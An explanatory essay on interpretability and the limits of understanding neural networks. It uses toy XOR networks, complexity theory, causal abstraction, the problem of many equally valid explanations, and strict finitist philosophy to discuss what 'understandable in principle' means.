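# What it means for a neural network to be understandable in principle but not in practice

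## What does it mean to say that a neural network is understandable in principle?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. An automatic process called training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them little by little until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Anyone who has a copy of the network can read every number in it and repeat every step of its arithmetic. But people can at best partly explain why a large network produces the outputs it does.

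The field of interpretability tries to supply such accounts. Its most detailed branch is mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers in this branch can observe and disturb every part of a network, an advantage that students of the brain lack. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) collects statements from neuroscientists and psychologists who expect this access to make networks far easier to explain than brains. *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, agrees that one can measure everything inside a network with perfect precision, but argues that the whole still eludes rational understanding. Dario Amodei,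 who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, conceded in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers have no precise idea why it chooses some words over others.

People often say that a neural network is understandable in principle but not in practice. "In principle" here means by some finite procedure, with no limit on time, memory or energy. "In practice" means with resources that a stated agent, such as a laboratory or a regulator, has or could get. The argument that a network is understandable in principle is short and fairly strong, and it is easiest to follow for a network with two working parts.

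### A network small enough to work by hand

The basic component of a network is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\mathrm{relu}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Adolfi and colleagues write the rule for a whole layer as $h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}W_i + b_i)$, where $h_i$ is the list of activations in layer $i$, $W_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ holds the biases, and $h_0$ is the input.

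The ReLU matters more than it looks. Without it, or something like it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single round of multiplying and adding, and there are simple tasks that one such round cannot do. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, a recap of a textbook chapter, uses the standard example of XOR, which returns 1 exactly when two binary inputs differ. No single straight line separates the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0. Two ReLU units are enough:

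$$A = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad B = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = A - 2B.$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $A$ | $B$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We can also easily explain why this works. Unit $A$ counts how many inputs are on, and unit $B$ is active only when both are. The network outputs the count but subtracts two when both inputs are on, which gives the correct output of 0 instead of 2.

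A language model does the same sort of arithmetic on a much larger scale. Its inputs are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The program turns each token into a row of numbers, passes the rows through many layers (some of which also combine information from different positions in the text), and calculates the probability that each token on the list comes next. To write a passage, it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. The model has billions of weights, and no one wrote explanations for them like those just given for $A$ and $B$.

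### What interpretability researchers look for, and how they test it

Such a gloss would describe features and circuits. A feature is something inside the network that stands for a concept a person can recognise, such as "how many inputs are on" in the toy case or the presence of a wheel in a network that classifies photographs. A single unit or a combination of units can carry a feature. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that produces a given behaviour. Amodei gives the example of a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which, together with the feature for "capital", activates one for Austin.

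To test whether a part does what they think it does, researchers intervene by setting some internal values by hand and watching what changes. Ablation removes a part, usually by holding its activation at zero. If one ablates $B$ in the XOR network, the four outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the last is wrong, which supports the reading of $B$ as the correction for "both on". Patching replaces a part's value with the value it had on some other input. If the input is (1, 1) and one overwrites $A$ with the 1 it had on (0, 1), the output is $1 - 2 = -1$. The network never outputs $-1$ on an ordinary input, because no ordinary input makes $A$ and $B$ both equal to 1. Patching can create such abnormal combinations in large networks too, and then it is not obvious how much one can infer from the result about normal operation.

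The toy network also shows why a claim about a circuit needs a stated range of inputs. Unit $A$ alone yields the right output on the input (0, 1), so one can reasonably call it the circuit for that input, but it fails on (1, 1). One can have a lot of evidence for local claims, which cover only listed inputs, without establishing a global claim, which covers every possible input.

Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion. For some years the main obstacle to understanding them seemed to be superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes as the hypothesis that networks hold more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision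 for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful problems. The newest evidence is more encouraging for reverse-engineering. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest to him that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job and that only 2–4% remain unexplained, though he warns that the figures depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. If he is right, most neurons in a large network can be understood individually, but that does not yet explain why so many of them, acting together, gave one answer and not another.

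All such findings call for caution, because the standard methods, including causal tests, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out this problem in networks whose weights are still random. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which the usual statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) An explanation that survives a few interventions has some support, but the same tests also need to fail on a network that has learned nothing.

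### The argument from enumeration

These difficulties do not weaken the argument that a network is understandable in principle, because that argument does not depend on finding features or circuits.

1. A trained network is a finite and explicit program. It has finitely many weights, a computer stores each in a fixed number of bits, and every operation on them is one that a person could carry out on paper.
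2. Every run ends. The number of layers is fixed, so one can work out the number of operations before starting.
3. The possible inputs are finite in number. An image has so many pixels, each with so many possible values, and a language model accepts at most a certain number of tokens from a fixed list.
4. Someone could therefore run the network on every possible input, write down the results, and settle any question about its behaviour by looking through them.

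For the XOR network, the table above is that record, and it has four rows. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the record for passages of exactly 1,000 tokens would have $50{,}000^{1000}$ rows, or about $10^{4699}$. This number is finite, which is all the argument requires.

The same reasoning applies inside the network. Activations also have a fixed number of bits, so there are only finitely many ways to set them by hand, and one could try them all. One could find the smallest circuit for a behaviour by testing every subset of the units. A network of $N$ units has $2^N$ subsets, so the toy network, with two units, has four. A long enough list even seems able to provide complete causal understanding, which is roughly an account that correctly predicts what the network does on every input and under every intervention.

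The argument covers only questions that can be answered from a recorded run, such as "Does the output ever exceed 1?" The question "Is the model ever dishonest?" qualifies only after somebody has said what in a record would count as dishonesty, and enumeration doesn't help with that. A chatbot may also give different replies to the same prompt, but the randomness enters when the program picks a token. The network itself outputs a list of probabilities, which the argument treats as a fixed function of the input.

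### Questions that no procedure can settle

The existence of a procedure can't be taken for granted, because some questions about the behaviour of programs in general can't be answered by any procedure, however long it runs. Alan Turing gave the classic example in 1936, which is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input.

Suppose a program $H$ could always correctly decide whether a program stops on a given input. One could then write another program, $D$, which takes the text of any program and uses $H$ to determine whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. $D$ loops forever if $H$ outputs "stops", and stops if $H$ outputs "never stops". When $D$ receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what $H$ outputs about it, so $H$ is wrong either way and cannot exist. Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable. Running the program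 and waiting does not solve the problem, because a program that has not stopped yet may still stop later.

A network with a fixed number of layers and a limit on its input avoids this problem because it always stops, so questions about its behaviour are decidable. (The argument from enumeration does not extend to a model that runs in an endless loop and keeps notes in an unlimited memory.) The remaining issue is how hard those questions are to answer. That difficulty may be as objective as decidability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* credits Alan Cobham with arguing in 1965 that the relative difficulty of computing a function is as intrinsic to it as the impossibility of computing it at all.

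### How the cost of a question grows

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a computation grows with the length of the input, usually in the worst case. The most important distinction is between polynomial and exponential growth. A polynomial running time stays below some fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^2$, while an exponential one has $n$ in the exponent. Enumerating every possible input to a network takes exponential time, because a network with $n$ input units that are each on or off has $2^n$ possible inputs, and each additional unit doubles the work.

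| $n$ | $n^2$ | $2^n$ | Time for $2^n$ steps at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | $1.07 \times 10^{9}$ | one second |
| 50 | 2,500 | $1.13 \times 10^{15}$ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ | 40 trillion years |
| 250 | 62,500 | $1.81 \times 10^{75}$ | $6 \times 10^{58}$ years |

At the same speed, $n^2$ steps for $n = 250$ take less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

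The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses two old problems about whole numbers to illustrate the contrast. Euclid's method checks whether two numbers share a factor in at most about five divisions per decimal digit, so anyone who can write the numbers down can also carry out the method. Trial division finds the factors of a single number by trying the smaller numbers in turn, so the work grows with the number itself, not its number of digits. A number with only sixty binary digits can be larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Both problems are decidable in principle. Theorists call the class of problems with a polynomial-time method P, and they conventionally treat problems in P as feasible to solve.

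### Finding an answer and checking one

Some problems seem very hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and no known method is significantly faster. But a computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up just 44,850 pairs. The list is a certificate, an object that lets a person check an answer without finding it again.

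NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that one can check in polynomial time. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently began the study of such problems in the early 1970s. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all of them. The friends problem is NP-hard, as are many problems in scheduling, routing and logic.

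The P versus NP question is whether NP-hard problems have fast methods. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) puts it informally as whether everything that is efficient to verify is also efficient to compute. Nearly all specialists expect the answer to be no, but as of December 2026 there is no proof, and Fortnow does not expect to live to see one. Calling a problem NP-hard therefore means that it has no polynomial-time method unless P equals NP. This implies less about individual cases. Fortnow allows that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, or that P could differ from NP while existing programs still handle the cases people care about well.

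Some facts about a network are easier to certify than their negations. If some input makes the network produce a forbidden output, that input is a certificate, and one run confirms it. If no input does, which is what a person worried about safety hopes, no single input can show it. A full record of runs on every possible input would show it, but checking that record takes as long as making it.

Knowing what a network's units do sometimes lets us prove a fact about its output without running the network. In the XOR network, $B$ is never less than 0 and never less than $A - 1$, so the output $A - 2B$ cannot exceed either $A$ or $2 - A$. The smaller of those two is never more than 1, so the output never exceeds 1. This proof holds even if the inputs are arbitrary real numbers, which could not all be checked one by one.

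A certificate need not provide that kind of insight. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and has passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and he judged it unreadable. Mathematicians can now be confident that the hypothesis is true, and can recheck the proof whenever they like. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute expects that getting from there to human understanding will be arduous.

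## Is complete causal understanding a well-defined goal?

Anyone who has a copy of a network's weights can already predict what it does on every input and under every intervention, though the argument from enumeration seemed to show that reaching complete causal understanding was a matter of having enough time. To predict what the network would do on some input with one unit held at zero, for example, they can set the unit to zero and run the network, and the prediction can't be wrong. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, agree that in an obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but add that these facts do not help people understand the principles behind its behaviour.

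If researchers have yet to achieve complete causal understanding, it must require more than having a complete causal model. It could mean having a simpler algorithm that matches the network under all interventions, or being able to answer any question of a stated kind within stated limits on time and computation. The difference between having the model and being able to answer questions about it matters a great deal when time is short. It hardly matters when time is unlimited, because anyone with the weights can work out the answer to any question that a finite record settles.

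### A simpler algorithm that matches the network

The usual way to make "matches the network" precise is causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are lists of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. An intervention overrides some of the rules. (Choosing an input counts as an intervention on the input variables.) Comparing the two models takes two translations. The map $\tau$ turns a complete state of the network, meaning the values of all its units, into a state of the algorithm. The map $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ is an abstraction of the network $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

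$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values that all the variables end up with. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Both routes have to end at the same state. In the simplest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, and $\tau$ ignores any units left over.

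The XOR network from earlier has units $A = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $B = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and output $y = A - 2B$. A natural candidate for a simpler algorithm uses only true and false. It computes whether at least one input is on (OR) and whether both are on (AND), and returns true if OR is true and AND is false. To translate the network's values into the algorithm's, we take OR to be false when $A$ is 0 and true when $A$ is 1 or 2, AND to be true when $B$ is 1, and the output to be true when $y$ is positive.

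| $A$ | $B$ | $y$ | $y$ translated | OR | AND | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | true | true | false | true |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | false | false | true | false |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | false | true | true | false |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | false | true | true | false |

The fourth and seventh columns agree in every row. The earlier patch overwrote $A$ with 1 on the input (1, 1), and the network output $-1$, which translates to "false". The patch itself translates to "set OR to true" in the algorithm. AND is true because both inputs are on, so the algorithm also returns "false".

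There are 48 cases: four inputs, four ways to treat $A$ (leave it alone or set it to 0, 1 or 2) and three ways to treat $B$. Ten checks cover them all. Four show that the units translate correctly on each input, and the other six, one for each row of the table, show that the output is right for every pair of values, however the pair came about.

This match is exact, but "all interventions" means only those that somebody has chosen to translate, which do not include $A = 0.5$. The translation also discards the difference between an output of 1 and an output of 2. An abstraction has to discard some detail, or it would be the same as the network.

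An exact match is a demanding standard for a trained network, so researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy. They patch values from one input into runs on another, do the same in the algorithm, and count how often the outputs agree. The result is an average that depends on which interventions they sample. Geiger and colleagues note that an earlier definition of approximate abstraction used the largest error instead. The choice matters because a score of 99% is compatible with failure on exactly the inputs that worry a safety researcher.

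### How many checks would there be?

Geiger and colleagues count the interventions for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then compares the two results. With three shapes there are $3^4 = 81$ inputs. There are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ ways to replace one of the intermediate results with its value on another input, and $81^3 = 531{,}441$ ways to replace both. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm and ran code to confirm that the two match.

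Realistic sizes are another matter.

| What one would enumerate | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Inputs of 4 tokens from a list of 64 | 16.8 million |
| Pairs of such inputs, for patching one fixed place | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Subsets of 1,000 components | $10^{301}$ |
| Inputs of 1,000 tokens from a list of 50,000 | $10^{4699}$ |
| Pairs of such inputs | $10^{9398}$ |

At a million runs per second, the first row takes 17 seconds and the second about nine years. Physical limits prevent any computer from ever finishing the other rows.

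These numbers do not show whether anyone can understand a large network, because they measure the number of cases rather than the work needed to cover them. One argument can cover many cases at once. For example, if all of a component's outgoing weights are zero, including it in a circuit makes no difference, so the number of subsets to check can be halved without running the network.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three units, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, $\mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$, and outputs half their sum. If $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, the units equal $x_1 - x_2$, 0 and $x_1 + x_2$, so the output is $x_1$. If $x_2$ is larger, the same argument gives $x_2$. This short proof shows that the network is correct for every pair of positive numbers, even though there are infinitely many.

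A description that is right for every input can still be wrong under interventions. Geiger and colleagues reduce this network to an algorithm that decides which number is larger and then copies it, which is right for every input. But if we run the network on (1, 2) and overwrite the first two units with their values on (6, 1), which are 5 and 0, the output is $(5 + 0 + 3)/2 = 4$. This is neither of the two numbers, so the network isn't copying anything.

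Short arguments like the one for inputs exist when a network has structure that they can exploit. Whether a given trained network does is a fact about that network, and counting its inputs doesn't reveal it. (Finding the circuit behind a behaviour is also provably hard in general, which is a stronger claim than that there are many subsets.)

### Several explanations can pass the same test

If complete understanding means knowing *the* algorithm that a network carries out, the goal is well defined only if there is exactly one. Even the XOR network has two. One uses OR and AND, and the other counts the inputs that are on and returns "true" if the count is exactly one. The counting algorithm matches the network if both units together are assigned to the count, so that the pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) stand for counts of 0, 1 and 2. Patching the pair as a whole then always has the same effect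 as changing the count. The algorithm with OR and AND covers more interventions, because it also allows changes to one unit at a time, but both algorithms satisfy the definition.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigated how common this is. It tested the field's two main strategies on trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively for explanations. One strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, then interpret its units as logic gates. The other is to propose an algorithm, then look for groups of units that match its variables under interventions.

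The researchers' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR. They found 85 circuits in it that made no errors. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the second strategy, they tried only two algorithms and found that both fit the network, with a combined 159 placements that scored perfectly.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates, since the search skipped the denser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but did not reduce it to one.

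Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Research on language models suggests that the problem persists at larger scales. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that differ in structure but have identical functions in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

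*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect that different subsets of a model's components can produce the same answer. Many components add their contributions to the model's final result, and the number of subsets grows so fast that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same total. A small difference in the total doesn't change the answer if the model's top answer leads by a clear margin. So the $10^{301}$ subsets of 1,000 components are not only too many to search, but also so many that we should expect several to work.

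How much this matters depends on whether the rival circuits do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* they do, so the only ambiguity is where in the network the computation takes place. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and finds circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. Both studies may be right about the circuits they examined. But the second result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to file a circuit with a regulator as evidence, because an equally careful analyst could have filed one that behaves differently.

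### With a powerful enough map, any algorithm fits

A more basic weakness of the definition of abstraction is that it puts no limit on the translation. Networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers usually apply a function called an alignment map to a layer's activations before looking for the variable. The map has to be reversible so that they can change the variable and convert the result back into activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves that task.

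The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third matter most. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input from them, compute what the algorithm would return after the intervention, and output activations that make the network return the same result. The map itself carries out the algorithm, and the network contributes very little.

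Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. One test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Of the Pythia models they tested, only the two larger ones learned to do this. Yet flexible non-linear maps aligned the same algorithm with models of every size, and did so perfectly even when the models' weights were still random. Such an alignment can hardly explain how a model does the task, since it can also be found in models that can't do it.

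The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a reasonable amount of data or that it will work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match no longer held.

### Can better rules for maps solve the problem?

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. The standard choice is linear maps, which include rotations of the activation space. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes don't.

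Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The experiment adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that controls the verb. Patching the combined variable then makes it look as if the model wrote "is" for men and "are" for women, even though the model keeps gender and verb choice separate.

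Sutter and colleagues then found the same effect in real models without adding any neurons. The more worrying case is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, because other researchers had proposed that a model might use a "carry the one" variable for this task. If it does, replacing the variable's value in $27 + 64$ with its value in $18 + 11$, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a variable that worked this way. But when they deleted the two dimensions in which they had found it, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

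Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use the variable. Plain rotations did not reliably produce the effect in these experiments, though a version of the theorem covers them under stricter conditions.

Another reply is that an explanation must do more than match the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the 2025 theorem with an old objection in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive account of computation, the claim that a physical system carries out a computation becomes trivial. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, since the map gives a person control over the network in principle, but they deny that every such algorithm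 explains much. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do on untested inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that.

I think this is mostly right, but they make a concession that matters here.

They find it hard to imagine what more than a causal match anyone could demand for one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time. Complete causal understanding, as defined above, concerns one fixed network, so a contrived match would qualify, even if it moves all the complexity from the algorithm into the map and doesn't help anyone understand the network. We can fix this by counting the map as part of the explanation and requiring the algorithm and the map together to be simpler than the network.

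That requires a measure of simplicity, and there are several. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and note that such measures can rank explanations differently. They want such criteria because two research teams had published apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. They also propose that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no small change to it improves the balance of accuracy against complexity. This rules out some bad explanations but can't guarantee a single best one, since two very different explanations can each be better than every small variation on it.

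### Answers at a stated cost

One can also accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This approach suits neural networks because their explanations can be tested directly. If two explanations predict different results for a particular input under a particular intervention, one run of the network shows which is wrong. If their predictions never differ, someone who only wants predictions can use whichever is more convenient. It is hard to find a case where the predictions differ, however, when there may be $10^{4699}$ inputs to search.

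Well-chosen interventions can reveal causal structure that others miss. Suppose two units both carry the right answer and the network outputs the larger value. Either unit alone is then a perfect circuit, and holding one at zero changes nothing. The output changes only when both are held at zero, which shows that the network has two sufficient pathways. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination and recommend richer, more targeted interventions as the remedy.

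The same paper proposes treating an explanation as a substitute for the network that answers a chosen range of questions. A researcher must state which questions the explanation should answer, how much weight each has, what form the explanation may take, and how to measure its errors. If the researcher also limits the resources used for each answer, complete causal understanding becomes a well-defined goal. It means being able to answer every question in the range to the stated accuracy and within that limit.

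Whether someone has reached the goal then depends heavily on the questions. Anyone who can run the model can answer "Would the model's next token change on this prompt if this unit were held at zero?" with two runs, so the weights are already enough for questions of this kind. For the question "Is there any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens on which holding this unit at zero would change the next token?", a single prompt would prove that the answer is yes, but no feasible number of runs can prove that it is no.

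A simpler algorithm helps here. In the XOR network, the algorithm with OR and AND lets us see immediately that holding $B$ at zero can change the answer only when both inputs are on. An algorithm that let us reason this way about a large model would be valuable even if several others matched the model equally well. Two laboratories with the same weights could then differ in how completely they understand the model, because one has the resources to answer questions that the other cannot.

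## Can a finite task be too large to count as possible?

The argument from enumeration treats any task that would end after finitely many steps as possible in principle. Strict finitists, also known as ultrafinitists, reject this because they think mathematics should admit only what people can construct or check in practice. For them, a table with $10^{4699}$ rows cannot exist even in principle, and perhaps the number $10^{4699}$ doesn't exist either. Very few mathematicians have ever held this view, but it is hard to refute, and the attempts to refute it or make it precise are the best guide to what "possible in practice" can mean.

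### From Bernays to Yessenin-Volpin

According to *Remarks on Two Papers of Paul Bernays*, the logician Paul Bernays presented his ideas on the subject in a lecture in Geneva in June 1934, while discussing L. E. J. Brouwer's school, intuitionism. Intuitionists regard numbers as mental constructions and accept a statement only if someone could in principle verify it, whereas Platonists hold that statements about numbers are true or false whether or not anyone could find out. As Haniková (2026) explains in *Vopěnka's Alternative Set Theory as a framework for feasible numbers*, Bernays pointed out that intuitionism may become unstable if one takes its demand for evidence literally and asks for evidence that people can get in practice, though he did not recommend doing so. His example, which Trlifajová (2023) cites in *Sizes of Countable Sets*, was the number $67^{257^{729}}$. Intuitionists treat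 it as the same kind of object as 10, although its decimal form would have about $10^{1757}$ digits.

In 1958 the logician Hao Wang called strict finitism "anthropologism". He also distinguished the platonist's "mathematics of being" from a "mathematics of doing".

Alexander Yessenin-Volpin, a Russian logician, actually adopted the position and tried to rebuild mathematics on it. In a passage from 1970 that Haniková quotes, he calls a number feasible if it is possible to count up to it. Zero is feasible. If $n$ is feasible then it is less than $10^{12}$, so $n+1$ is feasible too. But $10^{12}$ itself is not feasible. (At one number per second, counting that far would take nearly 32,000 years.)

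It sounds contradictory to say that 0 is feasible, that $n+1$ is feasible whenever $n$ is, and that $10^{12}$ is not feasible, because adding 1 often enough leads from 0 to $10^{12}$. Yessenin-Volpin described feasibility as an empirical notion, which means that mathematical induction need not apply to it. Induction is the principle that if something is true of 0, and is true of $n+1$ whenever it is true of $n$, then it is true of every number. He wrote that the "and so on" in "0, 1, 2, 3, and so on" extends "Up to exhaustion!" He also denied that there is only one series of natural numbers. In his view, the feasible numbers form one series, a longer series contains $10^{12}$, and we need explicit rules before we can treat a number in the first series as the same as a number in the second.

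The logician Harvey Friedman once pressed Yessenin-Volpin to say where the feasible numbers stop. *A Potentialist Conception of Ultrafinitism* (Hamkins, 2025) reproduces Friedman's account. Friedman asked whether $2^1$ was real, and Yessenin-Volpin said yes almost at once. He said yes to $2^2$ after a perceptible delay, and to $2^3$ after a longer one. A few questions later, Friedman realised that the answer would always be yes, but that the answer for $2^{100}$ would take $2^{100}$ times as long as the answer for $2^1$. If the first answer took one second, the last would take $4 \times 10^{22}$ years. Yessenin-Volpin therefore never had to name a last feasible number, and nobody would live long enough to hear him accept $2^{100}$.

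### If meaning rests on what people can do

The philosopher Michael Dummett was sympathetic to intuitionism and worried that the best argument for it leads further than intuitionists want to go. Dummett (1975), in *Wang's Paradox*, gives that argument roughly as follows:

1. People learn what mathematical expressions mean through training in their use, and this training consists of carrying out constructions and recording them.
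2. Such training cannot give anyone a grasp of something that goes beyond it, such as a kind of truth that nobody could ever recognise.
3. The meaning of a mathematical statement must therefore come from constructions that people can carry out and can recognise as proofs of it.

Intuitionists use this argument against platonists. The difficulty is the word "can". Nobody has ever learned the meaning of a numeral by carrying out a construction of $10^{100}$ steps, since all training uses constructions short enough to finish. A strict finitist can therefore turn the same argument against intuitionists by insisting that "can" in the third step means "can in practice". Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, describe this as the concern that Dummett's argument proves too much. (Their own remedy, feasibilism, equates "possible in practice" with "possible in polynomial time".)

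Dummett saw that refuting strict finitism would not be enough to save intuitionism. If strict finitism is incoherent, then either the argument for it differs in some important way from the argument for intuitionism, or both arguments are unsound.

The argument from enumeration depends on the same step from practice to principle. People understand what it means to settle a question by looking through a record because they have done it with records of manageable size. Anyone who claims that a record of $10^{4699}$ rows would settle a question about a language model assumes that this understanding still applies at that size. Dummett's argument gives a reason to ask what justifies the assumption, though most people will find it harmless.

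### Wang's paradox

Dummett thought strict finitism was incoherent, and tried to show it with a paradox he named after Hao Wang. Zero is small, and adding 1 to a small number always seems to give another small number. By induction, all numbers are small, including enormous ones.

This is a version of the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, yet removing nearly all of them does. It becomes a problem for strict finitism if "small" means, for example, that a person can in practice write down the numeral for $n$.

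Refusing to use induction with vague words may not block the conclusion, because any particular number can still be reached step by step: 0 is small, so 1 is small, so 2 is small, and so on. Only strict finitists can reply that if the number is large, the chain of steps is too long for anyone to follow, so it proves nothing.

Dummett therefore looked for a chain that was short enough. He called a number $n$ apodictic if people can follow a proof with $n$ steps. Suppose that nobody can follow a proof of a million steps but that people can follow one of 999,900. Let "$n$ is small" mean that $n+100$ is apodictic. Then 0 is small, because people can follow 100 steps. If $n$ is small, so is $n+1$, because a single extra step never seems to make a proof too long. After 999,900 applications of this rule, we conclude that 999,900 is small and so that a million is apodictic, which contradicts our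 assumption. By the strict finitist's own standard, a proof that people can follow has led to a false conclusion.

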